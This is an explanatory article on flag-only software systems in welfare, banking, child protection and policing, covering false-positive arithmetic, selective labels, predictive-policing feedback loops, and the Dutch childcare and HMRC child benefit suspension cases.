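# AI systems that only flag cases, and the people who decide on the flags

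## What a flag-only system is

In a flag-only system, software picks out cases that may need attention and a person decides what to do about each one. Banks use such systems to find stolen cards and laundered money, welfare agencies to find false claims, and social media companies to find posts that break their rules. Child protection services use them to sort calls to a hotline, and police forces to spot wanted people in a crowd. The flag is the software's mark on a case. It may be an alert on a screen, a place in a queue, or a file delivered to somebody's desk.

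Older systems use rules that staff write by hand, such as an alert for every cash deposit above a set sum. Many newer ones use machine learning: developers give a program many past cases with known outcomes, and the program finds the patterns that went with fraud or harm. Either way, the organisation has far more cases than staff, and it does not want a machine to refuse a payment or open an investigation by itself, which the law often restricts too. For example, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British welfare ministry, was testing a model to choose claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

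### From data to decision and back

The same ministry has published an unusually full account of an older system, which screens requests for advances on Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion in total. Advances attract fraud because the money goes out before much checking. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, describes how the department screens the requests, though the department withholds the model's design and the data behind it.

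When a request comes in, the benefit system sends details of the claim to the model, which returns a score estimating the probability that the request is fraudulent. The software flags the case if the score is above a threshold. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, reports that requests the Advances model scores above the threshold go to staff for review. Somebody has to choose the threshold. A lower one catches more fraud, but gives staff more to read and keeps more honest claimants waiting.

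A DWP employee then looks at all the relevant information and approves or declines the flagged request. Less commonly for such systems, the department both mixes in randomly chosen requests as a control group and withholds from the employee the score and the fact that a model made the referral, so the employee has to judge the request on its contents. If the employee approves it, the money typically arrives a day later than it would have without the flag. If the employee declines it, the claimant can appeal, as with any payment decision, or ask for another advance. The main Universal Credit claim is separate from the advance request.

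The employee's decision also feeds back into the model, because the department trains it on the outcomes of past requests. DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct when the employee refused payment. The department therefore judges the model by the decisions of the same employees who check its flags. If an employee wrongly refuses an honest claimant who never appeals, the department records the case as correctly detected fraud.

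The random group partly remedies this, because it provides decisions on requests that the model would have let through. The department reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk, but the share of flags that are right can't be worked out from that ratio. The outcome data can also reveal faults in the model. For some age groups, the model flagged requests more often than for the comparison group, while employees confirmed a smaller share of those flags, so the department decided to retrain it.

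The reviewer is the person who decides what to do about a flag, whether the job title is analyst, moderator, call screener or constable. A wrong flag, or false positive, is a flag on a case that should not have had one, and a missed case, or false negative, is one that should have been flagged but wasn't. An override is a reviewer's decision that goes against what the flag or score suggests, such as paying an advance that the model marked as risky or sending an investigator to a family with a low score. Overriding a low score is possible only where someone looks at low-scoring cases.

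### The same path in other settings

In banking, the best-known flags concern money laundering. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the FFIEC, the council through which US bank regulators coordinate their inspections, lists five parts of a sound system: raising alerts, managing them, deciding whether to report, filing a suspicious activity report, and watching the account afterwards. Software, a cashier or a police inquiry can start an alert. A bank analyst reviews it and can close it or send a report to the government. FFIEC inspectors check that the bank has a procedure for documenting decisions not to report, and that it has enough experienced staff. They also tell banks not to set the number of alerts solely to suit the staff they already have. Banks can be tempted to do this because a small change in the threshold can clear the queue.

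Payment fraud moves faster, and the customer behind the flagged payment is often the victim, tricked into sending money to a criminal. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) that since 30 October 2024 British banks have been allowed extra time to process an outgoing payment when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The limit is four business days, according to the FCA's letter to bank chiefs. Under the draft rules, as summarised by The Payments Association, the bank had to establish its grounds by the end of the next business day and need the time to contact the customer or somebody else. The reviewer's job is therefore easier than in most fields, because a phone call may settle the question.

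Software has begun to do part of the reviewer's work as well. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reported that a Nebraska bank said AI agents halve the time it takes to research an alert. A reviewer who works this way reads an AI agent's account of a flag that another program raised.

Benefit agencies flag cases for reasons other than fraud. US states including Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought tools that use AI to look for problems in food-aid cases. Blake notes in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that payment errors in that programme are largely unintentional and include underpayments, so a flag could in principle lead to a family getting more money. States also have a financial reason to find errors, because under a recent federal law most of those with error rates of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay part of the benefits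 themselves. Some flags are meant only to help the person flagged. The model in DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* marks claimants' messages that may indicate a risk of harm, so that case managers can answer those first. It replaced a manual process that took more than a day.

On social media, software flags posts, images or accounts. It estimates how likely each is to break a particular rule, or compares images with a library of known illegal ones. Users can also flag content by reporting it. A moderator, often working for a contractor, can leave the post up, remove it, limit its spread, suspend the account or refer the case to a specialist. The author can usually appeal. Large platforms also remove some material with no person involved, so one company may run both a flag-only system and an automatic one, sometimes based on the same likelihood score.

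Child welfare hotlines take calls from teachers, neighbours and doctors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has the most-studied system, the call screener gathers the details and then runs a tool that scores the referral from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a judge will order a child removed from home within two years. The screener and a supervisor decide only whether to investigate. According to the county's Department of Human Services, the investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

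Live facial recognition is a clear example of how police use flags. Cameras scan a street, and software compares each face with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers when a similarity score is above the threshold. An officer then has seconds or minutes to compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop the person. Someone stopped by mistake has no appeal of the kind that a benefit claimant has, but can explain on the spot and later complain or go to court.

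### Flags, recommendations, defaults and automated decisions

Organisations do not use these words consistently. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked the DWP how many claims its AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, and how many of those referrals had proved right. The minister replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures on referrals. Yet the Advances model does send requests to an employee who looks for signs of fraud and can refuse the money. Both can be true if that check counts as a review and not an investigation. The name matters very little to the person waiting for the money, so it is more useful to define a flag by its effect, which is to send a person to look at a case.

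The standard tool for making finer distinctions comes from engineering psychology. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The choice of action has a ten-point scale, which Sheridan had devised earlier with William Verplank. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the human learns of it afterwards or not at all.

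A pure flag scores high on the first two stages and near the bottom on the other two, because the software gathers and weighs the data but proposes no action. Neighbouring arrangements differ in what they add and in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the software supplies | If the person does nothing | Level for choosing an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A mark that the case deserves attention | The case waits | About 1 |
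| Recommendation | A proposed action | The case waits | 4 |
| Default | An action already selected | The case waits for a signature, or the action goes ahead | 5 or 6 |
| Automated decision | The action itself | The action has already happened | 7 or higher |

The DWP makes automated decisions too. A minister told Parliament in December 2025, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025), that the department informs people when it has made one and explains how to ask for a human to review it. The person therefore comes in after the decision and only on request, whereas a flag brings the person in beforehand. (Courts and data protection law draw the line with tests of their own.)

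Critics of the ten-point scale object that it treats control as a fixed quantity, so that the human must lose whatever control the machine gains. A flag-only system is supposed to be a counterexample that combines a great deal of automation with full human control. Whether it does so in practice depends on how it changes the reviewer's work. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", as when an analyst who once searched through accounts now clears alerts.

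### Two cases that strain the definition

A flag-only system can also set a default answer. In the Pennsylvania county, a score of 18 or more for a household with a child under 16 sets the form to "investigate", and a score of 12 or less where every child is at least seven sets it to "do not investigate". A supervisor can change either setting, so a person still formally decides and the system meets the definition of flag-only. But agreeing with the default takes less work than changing it. How strong the default is depends on whether a supervisor has to confirm it, which puts the system at level 5, or it takes effect when nobody touches it, which leaves the human only a veto.

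The other hard case is the one that the software does not flag. In its entry for the Advances model, the DWP says that humans make all payment decisions, but it also compares the delay on flagged requests with the delay on requests "approved automatically". Both can be true only if paying an unflagged request does not count as a decision. This hardly matters to the claimant, who gets the money, and the public bears the cost of any missed fraud. It matters much more where a flag would have brought help. If the software fails to flag a message from a claimant in danger, the message has to wait its turn, and a threatening post that scores just below the threshold may stay up without any moderator seeing it.

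A person decides each flagged case, but often no one decides the rest individually, and these are usually the great majority. The people who chose the threshold decided those all at once, in advance. It is still reasonable to call the system flag-only, as long as the claim of human review covers only the cases that reach a person.

### Where people disagree

The DWP considers the reviewer a real protection, and its fairness assessment calls the human decision the "ultimate safeguard". Sceptics think the reviewer is a formality, because somebody with a long queue and little time will approve most of what the software sends. Others worry that the reviewer makes a good model worse. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) describes fraud examiners who rely too heavily on a risk score or drift towards familiar kinds of fraud, though it recommends designing the work better rather than removing the examiners.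 Still others think that some flags should not exist at all, whoever reviews them. They can cite complaints like Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, which objects that a biased model scores about a million requests for advances a year.

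## How many flags are wrong, and which cases are never seen

If software looks for something rare, most of its flags will be wrong even when the software is good. This follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on bad design or careless staff. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on three numbers. The base rate *b* is the share of all cases that really are what the organisation is looking for. The detection rate *d* is the share of those real cases that the software flags, and the false-alarm rate *f* is the share of the other cases that it flags as well. Correct flags make up *b* × *d* of all cases and wrong flags (1 − *b*) × *f*, so

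$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent. Its software flags 90% of the fraudulent payments and 1% of the 999,000 honest ones. That gives 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so the precision, or the share of flags that are correct, is 900 out of 10,890, about 8%. The 1% false-alarm rate is the share of honest payments that are flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong. Most flags are wrong because there are 999 honest payments for every fraudulent one.

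If a reviewer then confirms 95% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, the bank blocks 855 fraudulent payments and 1,998 legitimate ones, so about 30% of its blocks are right. That is much better than 8%, but more than two-thirds of the customers whose payments it blocks have done nothing wrong. The other 145 frauds go through, 100 because the software missed them and 45 because the reviewer dismissed the flag.

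A reviewer who recognised every fraud would raise the share of right actions only slightly, to 31%, while one who confirmed only 5% of the wrong flags would raise it to 63%. The second improvement is harder to make because the honest payments that reach the reviewer are the ones that look most like fraud.

### Moving the threshold

The bank can't do much about the base rate, but it can move the threshold. The table uses invented but plausible rates for the same million payments.

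| Threshold | Fraud flagged | Honest payments flagged | Flags to review | Wrong flags | Precision | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 3% | 30,920 | 29,970 | 3% | 50 |
| Medium | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 2,698 | 1,998 | 26% | 300 |
| Very high | 40% | 0.02% | 600 | 200 | 67% | 600 |

At ten minutes a flag, the low threshold takes about 5,150 hours of review and the very high one takes 100. Each step down in threshold also adds more wrong flags per extra fraud caught than the step before. Going from very high to high adds about six, from high to medium about 40, and from medium to low about 400. Adding 400 may be tolerable if a flagged customer gets a text message, but it is hard to defend if the customer's account is frozen.

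Precision measured in one place is also a poor guide to precision in another. In *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026), a model flags 60% of suspicious accounts and 15% of innocent ones, and half of its flags are right. The paper compares this with ordinary bank monitoring, where fewer than one alert in twenty leads to a genuine finding, and puts the improvement at roughly tenfold. But a fifth of the accounts in its synthetic test data are suspicious. If one account in a thousand were, the model's precision at the same flag rates would be 0.4%, well below that of the systems it would replace. The paper warns that precision would fall at a lower base rate but does not calculate how far.

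*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) starts from a laundering base rate of about 0.1%. Developers often judge a model by its ROC-AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen real case above a randomly chosen innocent one. That measure ignores the base rate, so a model can do very well on it and still overwhelm analysts with false flags. The paper instead sets the threshold so that 90% of flags are correct in a trial period, then measures how much laundering the model still catches. This test is severe, because a model that caught 90% of the laundering at that precision could flag only about one honest transaction in 10,000.

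### What banks report

Real transaction monitoring seems to do about as badly as the invented bank's. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are wrong. An undated paper on the website of Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, gives a range of 70% to 95%. By its figures, 2% to 10% of alerts lead to a report to the authorities, and fewer than 10% of those reports are of immediate use to law enforcement.

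An alert counts as "wrong" here if an analyst closed it, though nobody established that the customer was honest. A report, likewise, is only a suspicion. Some published figures count alerts and others count cases, which are the minority of alerts that analysts keep open after a first look. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives the reports, estimated in 2020 that banks had evaluated 5.56 million cases in a year, at about 20 minutes each. According to Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020), the estimate assumed that 42% of cases lead to a report. A bank that reported 42% of its cases would report about 5% of its alerts if it turned about 12% of them into cases.

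FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million in 2022, but doesn't give the number of alerts. The 2% to 10% range would imply between 48 million and 240 million alerts a year, an estimate too wide to be of much use.

It is also unclear how many reports help to catch anyone. Tax investigators searched bank filings in 94% of their cases in 2025, but only 11.7% of the investigations they opened began with one. Both figures are shares of investigations, not of reports, so neither gives the reports' precision. The FBI's figures come a little closer to measuring it. About 20,000 of the 4.8 million reports named subjects of its cases in five crime programmes. That share understates the reports' value, since other agencies use them too and some may prove useful years later. GAO (2024), the US government's audit office, found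 that the government does not collect comprehensive data on financial crime across its agencies, so it is hard to know whether the effort as a whole works.

Better models can reduce reviewers' workload. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance software, describes a machine learning model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB that cut manual reviews by 51% while detecting 80% of suspicious cases. However, the 80% can only refer to cases that somebody had already identified as suspicious.

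### Outcomes that nobody records

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome a model learns from. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the standard example, which is bail. A court wants to predict who would miss a hearing or commit another crime if released, but it finds out only about defendants who were free before trial, because no such outcome exists for those held in jail.

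*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that developers want P(Y=1 | X), the probability of outcome Y for a person with characteristics X, but their records give them P(Y=1 | X, D=1), where D=1 means that somebody had already judged the person worth acting on. A child welfare agency, for example, sees the outcome of a hotline case only if a screener refers it for investigation. A model trained on those records learns how often harm occurs among the families that screeners referred, but the agency uses it to score every family.

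A flag-only system can make this worse, because reviewers see only the cases the software flags. How much worse depends on whether missed cases are discovered some other way. Victims of payment fraud usually notice the missing money and call the bank, but money laundering has no such victim to report it.

The simplest remedy is to examine some unflagged cases at random, as the DWP does with its control group for benefit advances. When the base rate is low, it takes many checks to find a missed case. In the invented bank, about 989,000 unflagged payments contain 100 frauds, so a reviewer who checked 10,000 of them at random would expect to find one.

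A cheaper method uses the differences between reviewers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that organisations often assign similar cases to reviewers more or less at random. If one screener investigates 30% of calls and a colleague investigates 50%, the colleague's extra investigations provide some information about the calls that the first screener would have dismissed, but none about calls that both would dismiss.

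For cases that are never seen, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes that the model treat a type of case as harmless if experts consistently dismiss it. This works if the experts are right, but if they all wrongly dismiss the same type of case, the model will learn to make the same mistake. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the further problem that a judge may see things in the courtroom that aren't in the data. Two defendants who look identical on file may differ in ways that explain why only one went free. Unless it assumes there are no such differences, the paper can only put bounds on how an algorithm would compare with the judge.

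### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Selective labels do more damage when people use the recorded outcomes to decide where to look next. Predictive policing is the best-studied example. Place-based systems forecast where crime will occur, and person-based systems list people likely to commit crimes or be victims of them. In both, officers decide how to respond.

PredPol, the best-known place-based product, borrowed its method from the study of earthquake aftershocks. After a crime, it raised the predicted risk nearby, then lowered it as time passed. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared police records with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reported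 that Lum and Isaac found 200 times more recorded drug arrests in West Oakland and around International Boulevard than elsewhere. When they fed newly discovered crimes back into the algorithm, it kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why with a simple model. An urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of that colour. The officer can't record crimes in the other area that day.

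Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. The urn's long-run share of red balls is still random rather than settling at half, and its probability distribution depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share is equally likely.

If the rates differ, the result is more extreme. The chance that the next added ball is red is

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

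where *n* is the number of balls for an area and λ is its crime rate. Crime therefore counts twice, once through the rate itself and once through the past records that decide where the officer goes. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, a fair allocation would send about 52% of patrols to B. In the model, B eventually gets all of them. When Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with figures from Oakland's two most-recorded areas, estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first, and the simulation converged on 100%.

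This assumes that police learn of crime only by finding it themselves. Residents also report crimes, wherever officers happen to be. If reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, these reports almost eliminate the loop: the paper's formula gives the 10% area 46.4% of patrols, close to its fair share of 47.6%. The effect of the loop remains larger where crime rates differ more, and the calculation optimistically assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. Still, the danger should be much greater for drug offences, which police mostly discover, than for burglary, which victims often report.

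Ensign and colleagues also proposed a fix. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, they should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there, and 10% of those they discover in the other area, before updating the model. In simulations this brought PredPol's forecasts back to roughly the right level, though they remained noisy. The fix relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues say it may fail otherwise.

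### Counting correct predictions in Plainfield

For *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), reporters at The Markup obtained 23,631 predictions that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. They counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in the predicted place during that police shift, which lasted more than 11 hours. Fewer than 100 were correct, a precision of under 0.5%. Precision was 0.6% for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1% for burglaries.

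The base rate of crime was too low for most of the predictions to be correct. The software issued about 80 predictions a day in a city of 54,000 people, where the highest number of crimes of any type reported in one day was 22. Even on that day, at most about a quarter of the predictions could have been correct.

Patrols might have lowered the figure by deterring the predicted crimes, but officers visited only 129 of the predicted locations, and the department said that even those visits were coincidental. Victims also fail to report more than half of all crimes. Counting unreported crimes would raise the figure, but it would still be low. The Markup did not compare the predictions with random picks or with an experienced sergeant's choices. The chance of a crime in a small area during one shift is very low, so half a percent might be many times better than picking places at random, or no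 better than the sergeant's choices.

### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's police tried person-based prediction in 2013 with the Strategic Subjects List, which was supposed to identify people at high risk of being murdered. The model counted how often police had arrested someone together with a person who was later killed, or with an associate of such a person. Staff at headquarters reviewed the results, so the 426 people on the list were not always the highest scorers. District commanders then decided, with little guidance, what to do about the people listed.

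*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Of the 405 people murdered in the following year, three were on the list. The list therefore included 0.7% of the victims, and by coincidence 0.7% of the people on it were killed. People on the list had 233 times the average resident's risk of being murdered, but precision was still very low because murder is rare. Adding the 17,754 other people with such arrest links would have included 64 more victims, with a precision of about 0.4%.

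The list did not make the people on it any safer, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting as similar people who were not on it. That estimate rests on only nine arrests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Officers told the researchers that they searched the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, police were using a list of potential victims to find suspects, and anyone who later judged the list by arrests would have overestimated its accuracy.

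The police later made much stronger claims. RAND's *Pitfalls of Predictive Policing* (2016) quotes their statement that three out of four shooting victims in 2016 were on the list, as were 80% of those arrested over shootings. These detection rates mean little without the number of people flagged. The version described at the time had more than 1,000 names. According to Upturn's *Stuck in a Pattern*, data released later covered almost 400,000 people, of whom almost 290,000 had scores that the police said would bring more scrutiny. The model's developers gave a more useful figure, that 29% of the top 400 people on a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a great improvement, although "involved" may include people arrested because they were on the list.

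### Prediction in 2026

Plainfield got rid of its software, and Geolitica shut down at the end of 2023. Its rival SoundThinking hired the engineers and took over the customers, but said it had not bought the crime prediction code. Forecasting by place has since become part of broader efforts to decide where to send patrols. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published in July 2026, treats it as an extension of hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols on the few places where crime clusters and has strong evidence behind it. Jillian Snider, who wrote the report, is sympathetic to forecasting but calls forecasting's results mixed.

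Law enforcement agencies also still make predictions about people. Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a September 2026 investigation by the news site 404 Media into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and other data. The units pass names to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. Much of the current growth in police AI is in other uses, though. Watford (2026) reported in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* that departments across the United States are adopting AI to draft reports, analyse evidence and manage body-camera data.

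### Compared with what?

Defenders of flagging make a good argument when they reply that somebody has to choose where to look, and that people choose badly too. If the invented bank's staff picked 10,890 payments at random, they would find about 11 frauds, while the software finds 900 by flagging the same number. Flags that are wrong 92% of the time can therefore be extremely useful. The urn model also applies to people working without software. A sergeant who sends patrols wherever they made arrests last month will create the same loop, and that loop is harder to correct because a sergeant's memory can't be filtered as easily as a program's data.

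Random selection is a weak baseline, however, and a more useful test is whether software beats experienced staff. Saunders and colleagues cite two field experiments on forecasting where crime will happen. In one, PredPol's forecasts beat those of crime analysts and patrols based on them reduced crime, but some of that study's authors had developed the software. The other found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary hot spots mapping. In Elgin, Illinois, officers told their chief that they could make similar predictions from experience.

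Even a flag that is more accurate than the staff may not justify the action taken in response. A 0.7% chance of being murdered is a good reason to offer someone help, but not to send officers to their door repeatedly. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had reviewed and approved an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that sending police to places where no crime will occur can do harm.

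Better data could settle much of this. Police could allocate some patrols by software, some by analysts' judgement and a small share at random, with the same number of officers in each group. They would need to record where officers actually went, which only two of 38 departments could or would tell The Markup. They should also vary what officers do on arrival, as Ratcliffe and colleagues did when they compared telling patrols about a predicted area with giving the area its own car. The outcome measures must not depend on where police look. In an article on the Chicago list, Upturn suggested surveys of victims and hospital records of gunshot wounds.

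Banks would need to publish how many alerts they raise, close and report, and have analysts investigate a random sample of unflagged accounts without knowing which accounts were unflagged. Law enforcement agencies would then have to tell the banks which reports proved useful.

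## When a flag already works as a decision

A system counts as flag-only as long as a person formally decides each flagged case, whatever happens to the flagged person before then. For example, a tax office could stop a family's benefit on the day the software flags them and have an official read the file two months later. The family would go two months without the money before the official made a decision.

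Three questions help to show how much a flag has settled before the reviewer starts. Does the flagged person lose anything, such as money, time or privacy, before a human looks at the case? Would the outcome have been different without the reviewer? Who has to prove what, and who loses if nobody proves anything?

Putting the burden of proof on claimants can also make an agency's software seem more accurate than it is. Suppose the software flags 1,000 claimants, of whom 500 are entitled to their benefit, and the agency ends payments to anyone who doesn't reply to its letter. If 50 of the entitled claimants don't reply, the agency will record 550 correct flags instead of 500. That number will rise if the agency makes it harder to reply.

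### Holds, investigations and suspensions

| Response to the flag | Cost before a human looks | Outcome without the human | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment hold | A delay, usually of hours or days | The bank refuses or releases every held payment | The bank needs grounds for suspicion, and the customer then explains the payment |
| Investigation | None if a person decides whether to open it; otherwise paperwork and worry | No finding, because somebody has to examine the evidence | The agency must find an error, often in records that the person has to supply |
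| Benefit suspension | Lost income from the first day | The money stays stopped | The claimant must prove entitlement |

When a bank automatically holds a payment, it inconveniences the customer before anyone reviews the case, and a delay of a few days can matter a great deal to someone buying a house. But British rules limit the delay to four business days, and a reviewer can change the outcome by phoning the customer. A customer who never answers may lose the chance to make the payment, but the money stays in the account.

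Whether a flag works as a decision to investigate depends largely on who opens investigations. In Allegheny County, a call screener can dismiss a high score, and the family is then not burdened by it. If an agency instead investigates every flagged case, the flag alone forces people to find documents and answer questions. A benefit suspension is the most severe of these outcomes, because the claimant loses income at once and may have no savings to live on.

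### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications by how likely they were to be wrong, and its staff checked the ones with high scores. Amnesty International found in its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* that one of the model's risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials who did the checking received no information about why an application had scored highly. They knew that something was supposed to be wrong with it, but had no particular fact to confirm or rule out. (Staff who check benefit advances at the DWP don't see the score either, but they don't know that a model made the referral, so they have no unexplained suspicion to defer to.)

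According to Amnesty, the Dutch tax authority suspended the benefits of parents whom the model selected and subjected them to hostile investigations. Under the authority's interpretation of the law, which the country's highest administrative court accepted until October 2019, a parent who had left a small part of the childcare costs unpaid could have to return the whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Later that year, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the risk model.

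In some of the worst cases, fraud teams rather than the model picked out the parents. The teams suspected a childcare agency and stopped payments to its customers as a group. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 for treating 232 families this way. Whether a model or a fraud team had picked them out, parents lost the money first and then had to disprove a suspicion that nobody had properly explained.

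### Child benefit and flight records in Britain

HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. People who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but many don't tell HMRC they have left. HMRC therefore had the Home Office match claimants against airline passenger records and flag those who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes what followed in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

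Both departments knew that the records were unreliable proof of where someone lived. The records included people who had booked a flight and not taken it, and left out returns by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border. So in a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked PAYE, the payroll tax system, for signs that a flagged claimant still worked in Britain. This removed about one match in eight. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, suspended payment in each case, and judged 61% of the claims ineligible.

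HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, but the experienced staff were not available in time, so it used temporary staff instead. It considered the payroll check too complicated for them and moved the check to the end of the process. A minister told Parliament that the purpose was "to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025).

By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. One of them was Simon Pilbrow, whose case appears in The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. He had taken his family to Vienna for five days in 2023, flying in and out of Heathrow, and HMRC told him it had no record of his return.

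By April 2026, HMRC had confirmed 14,156 of the suspended claimants (59%) as eligible and 9,010 (38%) as ineligible, with the rest still open. (It had earlier reported restoring 17,048 payments by the end of December, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026), but Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) notes that it later corrected its data.)

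The larger cause of the wrong suspensions was HMRC's policy of stopping payments first. The dropped check explains fewer than half of them, although it has attracted most of the criticism. When HMRC brought back a simpler version that autumn, the check cleared 5,327 people. The other 8,829 eligible claimants had to be cleared in other ways, and most of them would probably have lost their payments even if HMRC had never moved the check. The system does not cover self-employed people, for example. HMRC had used the check in the pilot and still suspended payments to 1,411 eligible claimants, 39% of those it investigated.

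HMRC adopted that policy partly because the law let it suspend doubtful claims and the pilot had found more ineligible claims than HMRC's other child benefit checks had. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, an internal document also said that suspension would have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility". HMRC was therefore using the loss of income partly to get a reply.

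Claimants had a month to reply with return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor. HMRC also sent a 14-page form with 73 questions for travel to most European countries, which it believes applied to the majority of claimants. It had predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants.

The figure of 14,156 wrong suspensions is the best available, but it isn't exact. It may be too low, because HMRC ended the benefit if a claimant didn't reply, and some of the 9,010 people it counted as ineligible may have been entitled to the money. It may also be too high, because from late October HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and some of those it cleared may have moved abroad.

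HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated any of these decisions. Staff suspended each payment by hand, following guidance, and later judged the evidence that claimants sent. But the checks before suspension removed only 5% of the matches, for reasons such as the claimant's death or a government posting abroad. For the rest, staff had little to go on except the travel match, and they lacked the payroll records that could have led to a different result. In the busiest week they opened 5,240 enquiries.

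HMRC changed the process when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and those who reply in time keep receiving the money throughout. They need two kinds of evidence instead of four, but still bear the burden of proof. The payroll check comes first again, and the travel data includes ferries and trains. HMRC began with only 50 new enquiries a week. Marks (2026), the head of HMRC, told MPs that such work must be "fair, carefully controlled and with proper safeguards".

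### Choosing claims for review in 2026

The DWP is testing a model for Universal Credit reviews called Targeted Case Reviews. In its October 2026 answer to UK Parliament, the department listed these reviews among its measures against fraud. IBTimes UK reported that researchers have warned the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage.

The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* describes the reviews as a check that people are getting the right amount, so a review can also find that the department has paid someone too little. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) write in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* that millions of people will go through a review in the coming years. Their interviews with 22 claimants led them to question how the department can keep the process fair.

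The decision that matters for the cost test is whether to open a review, which is one of those the DWP reserves for its staff. A wrong flag has no effect on the claimant if an employee examines the claim first and can drop it, but if the flag leads straight to a review, the claimant has to produce evidence because of the flag alone.

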